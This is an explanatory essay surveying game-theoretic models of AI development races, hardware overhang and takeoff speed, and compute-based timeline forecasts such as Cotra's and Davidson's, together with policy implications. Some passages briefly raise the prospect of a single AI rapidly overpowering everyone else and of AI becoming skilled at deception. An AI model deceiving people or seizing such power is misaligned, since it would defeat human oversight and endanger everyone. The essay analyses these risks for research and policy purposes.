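In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, argues that this kind of "cliff" drives such races to the bottom. When two teams have equal scores, each has a strong reason to give up a little safety, because doing so turns a tie into a certain win.

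A team has less incentive to cut precautions if a small cut only slightly raises its chance of winning. Suppose two teams each have a 50% chance of winning and, if they win, an 80% chance of building a safe AI. One team could raise its chance of winning to 55% by cutting precautions, which would lower its chance of building a safe AI to 76%. If the team places no value on a rival's success, the cut raises its expected payoff from 0.40 to about 0.42. If it values a rival's success 0.8 times as much as its own, the cut lowers its expected payoff from 0.72 to about 0.71, so it should keep its precautions.

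Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put this uncertainty into the 2013 model, with two states as the competitors. They add a number *m*, called decisiveness, which measures how much a lead in score affects the result. The odds that the leader wins are

exp(m × lead) to 1

At *m* = 0 the winner is random. At *m* = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and at *m* = 20 it gives 88%. The 2013 model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

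More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety does more to improve a racer's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public information is harmful. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. In less decisive races, public information is safer because close rivals have little reason to sacrifice safety for a small lead, while a state that does not know its rival's capability may still cut safety for fear of being behind. Having no information is at least as safe as having private information at any level of decisiveness.

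It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. The 2013 warning about public information is more relevant if developers can reach transformative AI mainly by building larger versions of current systems than if they still need a major new idea.

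The 2023 paper also compares the model with several historical races. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proving they had them. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of private information, in which a country that wrongly thinks it is behind takes risks to catch up. They use the space race as their example of close rivals with public information. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own into orbit four months later, after a failed attempt in December.

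These cases fit the model but are not a strong test of it. The countries differed in many ways besides what they knew. Building many missiles quickly is also different from building them carelessly, and in the model carelessness causes disasters.

### Disasters that the loser causes

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is doubtful for AI, since a team that is about to lose may already be testing or selling a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner's precautions count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the remaining 1 − γ.

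When two teams have no information, μ is 2, enmity is 1 and the higher score always wins the race, the paper's formula for the equilibrium reduces to *s* = γ. If only the winner's precautions matter, γ is 1 and the risk is zero, as in the table. If the loser's precautions matter equally, γ is 0.5 and the risk is 50%. At this level of enmity, a team gains nothing if its rival succeeds, so it ignores the harm that its own carelessness would do if the rival won.

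However, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain in a summary of the paper that weaker teams become more careful when their choices matter even if they lose. They find that this effect is smaller than the temptation to leave safety to others. So if losing teams can cause disasters, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager want governments to pay more attention to the most capable teams, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

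As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the 2013 model gives every firm a payoff of 0 after a disaster, so it assumes that a disaster hurts all of them equally. That is reasonable for human extinction, but a smaller accident that mostly ruins the company responsible would hurt the winner more than its rivals.

### Competitors that can respond to each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once. Real developers can watch each other for years and change course, which gives them another use for information about their rivals. A firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and both may hold back because they expect this response.

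*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

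If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose two firms start level with safety knowledge, which advances at half their top speed. Their profits grow by 20% a year if both race, but by only 10% a year if both keep pace with safety. Keeping pace is better for both if the disaster risk from racing is equivalent to a constant hazard of more than 10% a year. Even then, they may continue to race because each expects the other to.

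Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that can hide its best systems before releasing them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking away becomes more attractive. This is almost the opposite of the 2013 result, in which firms decide only once and knowing that a rival is close may provoke a dangerous sprint. Here the firms interact repeatedly, and the same knowledge helps deter one.

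*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about deterrence and describes conditions in which competitors race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. The difference probably depends on what happens when one firm stops. If a firm's rival will launch a dangerous system anyway, stopping does not protect the firm, so a larger catastrophe gives it no extra reason to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses leaves its rival in the lead, and the rival then has its own reason to avoid a disaster that would end its profits.

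### Shared hazard and the speed of development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also treats the risk as shared, but studies the labs' speed instead of their precautions. The model begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while safety research always receives 5%. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

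The labs go faster than they would under a common rule that maximized their joint profits, for two reasons. First, a lab that slows down makes its rivals' businesses safer as well as its own, but it counts only the benefit to itself. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Second, a lab that slows down becomes less likely to win the prize. This does not matter to the industry as a whole, because some lab will win it anyway.

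Gan expresses both effects as a hurdle, the reduction in hazard that a lab demands before it will accept one more month of delay:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a lab values a payoff that comes a month later. The number κ measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the hurdle is

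3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

The hurdle under a common rule is only 0.25%. Without a contest for the prize it would be 0.75%, so labs would still go too fast even if none of them could gain by finishing first. In the main example, racing labs take 18 months to get through the period and have a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under the common rule.

These figures depend on a set of assumptions and are not a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then picks the value of κ that produces this result. In the main example, the contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over whether the contest or the externality is removed first. If the chance of catastrophe in a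 race is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs race at the assumed speed, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. The claim that labs go too fast is therefore better supported than any estimate of how much of the excess speed is due to the prize.

Labs that can choose their speed may also undo some of the benefit of extra precautions. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk in a race would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would increase their spending on capability research. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a team that becomes safer always becomes slower.

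In Gan's examples, the risk rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan assumes here that the total hazard at a given level of research does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, each lab may do less research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

Gan differs most from the 2013 model on openness. In that model, if all teams had the same capability and knew it, the gap Δ would be zero and the winner would take no precautions. Gan finds that labs that publish their discoveries immediately, which also makes them equally capable, slow down to the pace of the common rule. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model can still get ahead by cutting safety, whereas a lab that publishes everything advances its rivals as fast as itself. Its research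 cannot improve its chance of winning the prize, but does add to a hazard that it shares in full.

Knowing how capable a rival is can therefore have a very different effect from knowing how to build what the rival has built. But complete openness would be hard to achieve. A lab that delayed publication would regain a head start, and one that kept some research secret would have a reason to speed up that research. Published discoveries would also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out.

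## Whether a late arrival would be more sudden, 2010 to 2014

The speed of change after human-level AI arrives depends partly on how many copies of it people can run, and therefore on how much computing power already exists. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) used this to argue, in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, that the later such AI arrives, the more sudden its effects are likely to be.

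### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg were replying to a popular way of forecasting AI. Computers had been getting cheaper at a steady rate for decades, so a forecaster could estimate how much computing the brain does and then work out when a machine of that power would be affordable.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made such an estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starting from the retina at the back of the eye. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each with a million points. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes

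10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, had already tried to date the stages of AI progress in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He expected human-level AI in particular fields between 2001 and 2055. Ten years later there would be as many of these AIs as human computer scientists, whose number he put at 10,000. After another 11 years, AI would greatly surpass the whole human scientific community. His predicted takeoff therefore lasted about two decades, and its speed depended on the price of machines and how much people spent on them.

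Shulman and Sandberg summarize the general argument that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Its premises are that processing power greater than the brain's will be cheap within several decades, and that someone will then probably write the software within about twenty years.

Sandberg described their reply in a post about a talk the two gave, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He found the forecast of cheap hardware quite plausible. Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, because someone with a fast computer still may not know how to program a mind, and Sandberg thought the evidence partly supported them. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision. But since 1970 computing power had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in what machines could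 do.

One explanation is that AI depends on a series of rare insights, each building on earlier ones. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten, because researchers need the results of one experiment to design the next.

### What happens if the software comes late

If hardware is the main obstacle, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer. The first such system might need a leading supercomputer or all of Google's servers, which would leave little capacity for more copies. The takeoff could then go only as fast as people got new chips.

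If software is the main obstacle, computers will keep improving after they are powerful enough for human-level AI. When someone writes the program, there will be a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power than the program needs, and its makers can immediately run many copies or run it much faster.

Suppose that a project has a fixed budget, that this budget first buys enough computing power for one human-level AI in 2030, and that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. If the software is ready in 2030, the project starts with one AI. It has about 100 by 2040 and 10,000 by 2050. If the software takes until 2050, hardware has had 20 years to improve:

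20 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13.3 doublings, and 2^13.3 ≈ 10,000

The project can run 10,000 copies on the first day. The number in 2050 is the same in both cases, but people have had twenty years to get used to AI in one and none in the other.

Sandberg concluded that someone optimistic about software should expect an early takeoff that at first goes only as fast as hardware improves, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff.

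There are at least three ways to make that argument, though. The simplest is that hardware could remain the obstacle for most of the century if chips had stalled in 2015, or if the brain does far more computing than Moravec thought. AI would then arrive late and still have little spare computing power to use.

The software might also arrive in stages, with a wasteful program working long before an efficient one. In the example, suppose that in 2040 someone finds a method that needs 100 times as much computing power as the efficient program of 2050. By then the budget buys exactly that much, so the project can run only one wasteful AI. The danger remains, because if that AI soon discovers the efficient program, the same computer can run 100 copies of it.

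Writers use "hardware overhang" for both situations. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* applies it to hardware that is already available when developers first have the software for powerful AI. Other writers mean the gap between the computing power the first AI uses and the smaller amount a better program would need. A world can have almost no overhang in the first sense and a large one in the second.

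The remaining defense of a late but gradual takeoff is that Sandberg's explanation for the delay also applies to the AIs. If progress is slow because each experiment depends on the last, 10,000 AI researchers will have to wait for experiments too. Running the AIs faster would speed up their thinking, but not a test that takes a month on any computer. I think this is the most serious weakness in the 2010 argument, because whatever delays AI may also slow progress after it arrives.

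Sandberg thought a sudden takeoff would be dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, especially after decades of disappointing results, and there would be little time to make the AIs safe. The first developer to succeed would also gain a large advantage, so rivals would be tempted to compromise on safety.

He suggested building institutions that could cope with a late breakthrough, or even slowing the improvement of chips. Neither seemed likely, because few people will fund preparations for something they do not expect, and hardly anyone wants slower computers. The alternative was to make the takeoff happen earlier, by solving the software problems sooner or by developing brain emulation while computing power was still scarce. All of this concerns AI that is late because the software is hard, rather than because a government deliberately delays it.

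### Bostrom's assessment of faster hardware

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom concluded in his 2014 book that faster progress in hardware would probably be bad for the world on the impersonal view, partly because superintelligence would come sooner and developers could rely more on brute force.

Bostrom saw advantages as well as disadvantages in a larger overhang. A faster takeoff makes a singleton more likely, which he counted as a benefit. But people would have less opportunity to respond during it, and it would be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Cheap hardware would also help small projects, which he expected to care less about safety.

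Better hardware has indirect benefits too. It made the internet possible, which helped people who worry about AI risk find each other and work together. Bostrom thought computers were probably already good enough for most purposes like this. Kenzi Amodei objected that people could have said the same about machines in the 1800s or computers in the 1960s, and would have been wrong.

Faster hardware progress adds to this kind of overhang only if software is the bottleneck. Suppose that, in the earlier example, hardware starts improving in 2010 and the software arrives in 2050 regardless of hardware progress. If hardware doubles every 18 months, the project can run 10,000 copies in 2050. With a doubling every 12 months it can run about 100 million, and with a doubling every two years only about 100. If the software is ready early, a doubling every 12 months instead of 18 brings the first AI forward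 from 2030 to about 2023 and makes the takeoff after that somewhat faster, but creates no such overhang.

### What had happened by 2026

The AI of 2026 only partly tests these arguments, because it still cannot replace a person in many jobs. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work and found that none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*).

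Still, developers have reached this point by spending as much on computing power as they can afford, which is what the hardware-limited case predicts. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Suitable chips are also not sitting idle in large numbers. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, seems to be growing much faster than supply. At these prices, small projects have not gained ground at the frontier in the way Bostrom feared.

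The hardware-limited case also implied, wrongly, that the first AIs would be rare. Sandberg imagined a program that needs an enormous computer just to run, but modern AI needs one mainly for training, and the same chips can then run many copies. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI chips that manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models. Working day and night, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

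These figures overstate what is available for any one purpose, because companies also need chips for training and experiments, and data centers take time to build. The comparison also covers only hours, not the quality of the work.

The number of copies that existing chips can run is also rising, because models of a given ability are becoming much cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

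If the whole fall in price came from more efficient software, chips that ran 1,000 copies of a model could run 13,000 equally capable ones a year later. A 10,000-fold gain, which took 20 years in the example, would take a little over three and a half years. The true gain in efficiency is probably smaller. Companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it, so part of the fall may be a fall in profits. Better chips probably account for another small part, since the price of computing falls only about a sixth as fast. The decline also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

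*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the test and the level of performance. Even at the lower rates, a very expensive AI does not stay expensive for long. There was little spare hardware when today's AI arrived, but an overhang in the other sense has been growing since.

The need for new chips would also hold back a takeoff less than Sandberg expected. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, although raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. At that rate, capacity doubles about every five and a half months instead of every 18.

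A takeoff might also be abrupt without any overhang. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* argues that intelligence probably has threshold effects. Intelligence evolved gradually from chimpanzee level to human level, but the consequences were abrupt. If AI crosses a similar threshold, change could be sudden even with a steady supply of chips.

### Whether software alone could drive a takeoff

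If AI can find ways to make AI cheaper and more capable, progress could become self-reinforcing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and keeps improving its own software on existing hardware. Such a takeoff could be very fast because it wouldn't depend on manufacturing new chips.

The main obstacle to acceleration is that each improvement takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

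Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two ways in which better AI adds to research. AI can become more efficient, producing more research per unit of computing power on tasks it already does, or more capable, doing a larger share of the tasks. The model holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed and calculates a return for each:

efficiency returns = λη / β

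capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much adding research helps when some of it duplicates other work. *η* measures how much improvements in technology raise AI's efficiency, and *μ* measures how much they shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. *σ*, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another.

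Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of progress. If it becomes more capable but no more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

From recent data, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, since existing estimates differ by a factor of about ten. Self-sustaining acceleration never happens in the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens 85% of the time in the 20% with the fastest.

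Acceleration can be self-sustaining and still slow, so the 49% is not the probability of a sudden takeoff. In the long run of this model, each doubling of cumulative research takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, where *r* is the lower of the two returns. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With *r* at 1.07, ten doublings take about eight years, not much less than the ten they would take at a constant pace. With *r* at 2, they take about two years, and almost half of them happen in the last few weeks.

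The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and for training new models. In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss why this could matter. Some of the most important advances, including the transformer design behind current language models, show their benefits only at large scale, so AI researchers who can run only small experiments might overlook the next one. Skeptics also point to a shortage of data, or to AI that does well in the laboratory but badly outside it, but Davidson doubts that either would stop the process.

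The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the historical evidence for a runaway takeoff. Bostrom had argued that a roughly constant design effort doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, so more intelligent designers should double it ever faster. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper explains that the effort was growing, and that AI improved much more slowly than hardware did. This undermines Bostrom's argument, but not necessarily Tadepalli's, in which research effort also has to grow and AI supplies that growth.

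The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that AI will supply it so easily. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, while people keep the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster.

The best direct evidence comes from METR, an AI evaluation group that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative,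 because Anthropic redacted it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, which makes it more plausible that software contributed a lot. But Anthropic was adding computing power throughout, whereas in a takeoff driven by software alone, its researchers would have to work with a fixed stock of chips.

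## How forecasts came to rest on computing power, 2018 to 2024

In the 2009 survey at AGI-09, many participants expected human-level AI to come from theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. About ten years later, influential forecasts assumed instead that a large company would build transformative AI by training a very large model, and that the date would depend mainly on when someone could afford enough computing power.

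Forecasters turned to computing power because of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. According to Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, impressive results kept arriving only after computing became cheap enough for simple methods to work, although many researchers had believed that general AI would require the right theory of intelligence. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the best-known forecast of this kind, adds that many of the successful algorithms were decades old.

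This view also made forecasting easier, because chip prices and company budgets follow trends that a forecaster can extend, whereas nobody knows when a researcher will have a decisive insight.

### How much computing power it would take

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. She used the human brain as evidence of how much computing general intelligence requires, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

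Cotra's main estimates use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

*F* is the computing the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra started from about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and multiplied by ten, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values the model learns. A network that did this much computing and was built like those of 2020 would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. *KPᵅ* is the number of data points needed to train it. With *α* at about 0.8, a model with twice as many parameters needs about 74% more data.

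*H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This is about one second for a model that predicts the next word, but could be years for one that has to learn skills whose results take that long to appear. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

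Suppose the horizon is 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, and training takes 10¹⁴ data points. The total is

10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

This matches the middle of Cotra's medium-horizon estimate, one of six "biological anchors" that she combined:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
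| Short horizon | Brain-like network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like computing, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

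The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. The evolution anchor assumes about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. This anchor is ten trillion times larger than the lifetime anchor, so the brain alone does little to narrow the estimate of how much computation is needed.

### When someone could afford it

Cotra then projected three trends:

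- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles about every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.
- Better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

Ajeya Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Eight halvings of the price by 2040 would raise this to 2.6 × 10¹⁹, and the budget would have grown to about $180 billion, enough to buy 4.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If algorithms also improve 256-fold, ignoring the limits, the training run would be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods. This is enough for the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which have a combined weight of 30%, but not for the others. Each anchor covers a wide range, so the probability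 of having enough compute rises smoothly from year to year.

Cotra's full calculation gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability rises by an average of about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.6 points a year from then until 2100. She gave 2050 as her median.

She thought the model probably overstated the chance of an early arrival, because regulation or some other obstacle could get in the way. She also thought it probably understated the chance of a late one, because by then researchers would have found approaches other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

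### The revision to 2040

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) made her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier. Her new probabilities were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was that Cotra now thought automating most of AI research would be enough for AI to be transformative. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. If people on their own would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that sped up AI research tenfold would cut that to about one year.

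The lower bar also made it more plausible that short horizons, meaning short training tasks, would be enough. Cotra had expected a transformative model to need the ability to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, which might take very long training tasks. An AI programmer could do without that ability because it could learn from the huge amount of code people have written. Cotra therefore gave real weight to the possibility that a model much like GPT-3, scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, would be enough.

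She also found that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. Under her three trends combined, the available computing doubles about 1.3 times a year, so this mistake alone delayed her forecast by about two and a half years.

In the new forecast, the probability of transformative AI rises by almost four percentage points a year in the late 2030s, then by only one point a year in the 2040s. When readers questioned this, Cotra replied that the boom in spending could not last. If companies were already spending tens of billions of dollars on a training run without getting transformative AI, they would find it hard to keep raising their budgets quickly. If transformative AI arrived late, investment would therefore probably be growing more slowly by then.

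Cotra also described who would probably build transformative AI. She gave only about a 15% chance that training it would cost less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that its developer would be worth less than 2% as much as the largest technology companies. She thought a small laboratory was much more likely to grow into a very large company first, as OpenAI and Anthropic have since done.

### AI that speeds up its own development

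Cotra's 2020 model treated progress in chips and algorithms as trends that continue at their own pace. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, let AI change that pace. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built the model around effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

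If algorithms become ten times as efficient, each FLOP counts as ten. The growth rates of the three terms add together, so faster growth in any one brings the milestone closer.

Davidson starts takeoff earlier than most writers do, at the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Takeoff ends when AI could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

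Davidson's best guess is that the second milestone takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is plausible. If people alone drive progress, effective compute grows by a factor of ten about every two years, so closing the gap takes eight years. A more careful model of investment raises this to 12 years. When AI also starts to do some of the research on chips and software, and its earnings attract more investment, the estimated takeoff time falls to about five years.

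Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs. The median takeoff lasted three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. None of these takeoffs requires a sudden breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous from one millimeter to the next but still too steep to ski down.

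Takeoff speed depends most on how hard it is to build human-level AI. If it is easy, the gap is probably smaller, and developers can cross it faster because the largest training run still uses only a small share of the world's chips. If that share is 1% when takeoff begins, raising it to 30% would multiply the run's computing power by 30 without any new chips. On a logarithmic scale, that would cover about three-quarters of a 100-fold gap but less than 40% of a 10,000-fold gap. Takeoff is also faster if AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, and slower if some important tasks can still be done only by people.

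This complicates Shulman and Sandberg's argument that a late arrival would be more sudden. In their argument, spare hardware accumulates before the software is ready. Davidson's extra hardware is already in use by other people, and there is most room to divert it if human-level AI comes early. These effects could both be real, so the date alone does not determine how abrupt the change will be.

Davidson expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year. Algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and AI would multiply the research effort more than tenfold. If that produced ten doublings in a year, software alone would raise effective compute a thousandfold, although diminishing returns would reduce the gain.

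Davidson's model gave a median of 2043 for human-level AI when it used Cotra's estimates of the computing required, compared with 2053 in Cotra's own model. Davidson's model left out data shortages and delays in deploying AI. It also could not predict when AI would become good at deception, which matters a great deal for the transition risk.

### One agent or many services

In its framework, Epoch AI makes a general case for forecasts like these, arguing that computing power is likely to be a tighter limit than other inputs, though those matter too. When developers divide computing power efficiently between larger models and more data, a hundredfold increase in computing power requires only about ten times as much data. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that better algorithms may also depend on computing power for experiments. It warns that some tasks, especially in robotics, may depend on data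 that is hard to collect.

If computing power is the main limit, a single AI cannot easily get far ahead of the rest of the world, because it would need far more chips. Epoch AI therefore estimated a less than 20% chance that one system would rapidly become more powerful than everyone else combined. It expected many AIs to speed up research throughout the economy, and gave transformative AI a 47% chance of arriving before 2043.

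Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer, had described a setting of this kind in detail in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Companies build AI systems to do particular jobs, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Drexler expected AI to take over more and more of the work of building such systems, until people could quickly obtain a service for almost any task. Some services would do their tasks far better than any human could. Advances in AI would speed up further advances, but no single agent would have to improve itself or pursue its own long-term goals.

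In this setting, people would not have to trust one system with everything. A service that designs drugs could have a narrow task and a fixed budget, and people could check its work with separate systems. They could also use advanced services for safety research before anyone built a powerful general agent. The larger dangers would come from people using the services to build weapons, and from firms or states automating important decisions faster than anyone can supervise them. The transition risk would then depend more on institutions and less on whether a single system has the right goals.

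Drexler's picture is less plausible if a general system is cheaper or more convenient than a collection of specialized ones. Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-4, released in 2023, achieved top results on many tasks with little task-specific training. Since then, companies have increasingly sold general-purpose models that also act as agents. But Drexler was right that developers would use AI throughout the development of better AI, and so far no single system has become far more capable than the rest. Davidson's model is compatible with either picture, though he thinks it fits many narrow AIs working together somewhat better.

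### From the setting to policy

Forecasts based on computing power also implied that governments could change when transformative AI arrives by controlling chip production. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that chip factories cost billions of dollars and are easy for governments to control. The reader argued that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, forecasts that assumed no such delay would have left out one of the most important factors.

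What governments should want from such control depends on their values. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper they had been circulating since 2016, tried to say something useful without choosing between ideologies. They asked how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change a policy-maker's priorities, whatever those priorities are now. If someone gives economic equality a weight of *X* today, the new weight is

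f_Y(X)

where *Y* stands for those circumstances. They call this a "vector field" approach, because it gives a direction of change from many different starting points.

The more a good outcome could improve people's lives, the more important it is to reach superintelligence eventually and, on the person-affecting view, to reach it soon. But someone who cares little about the distant future might prefer superintelligence to arrive only when they are close to death, because until then they have more to lose from the transition risk.

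People of every ideology have a reason to put more effort into safety because extinction is possible. The danger of a race, or of a cheap invention that could destroy humanity, makes international cooperation more valuable than in ordinary politics. Bostrom and colleagues also consider favoring a path that gives one actor enough power to stabilize the world if cooperation fails. If computing power is the main obstacle, that actor would probably be a very large company or a government, and many people would have good reason to worry about how it used its power.

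The approach shows which considerations should gain weight, but not how much. Two governments could agree on all of those considerations and still disagree about whether ten more years of safety research are worth the deaths that transformative AI might prevent by arriving sooner.

### What AI researchers expected

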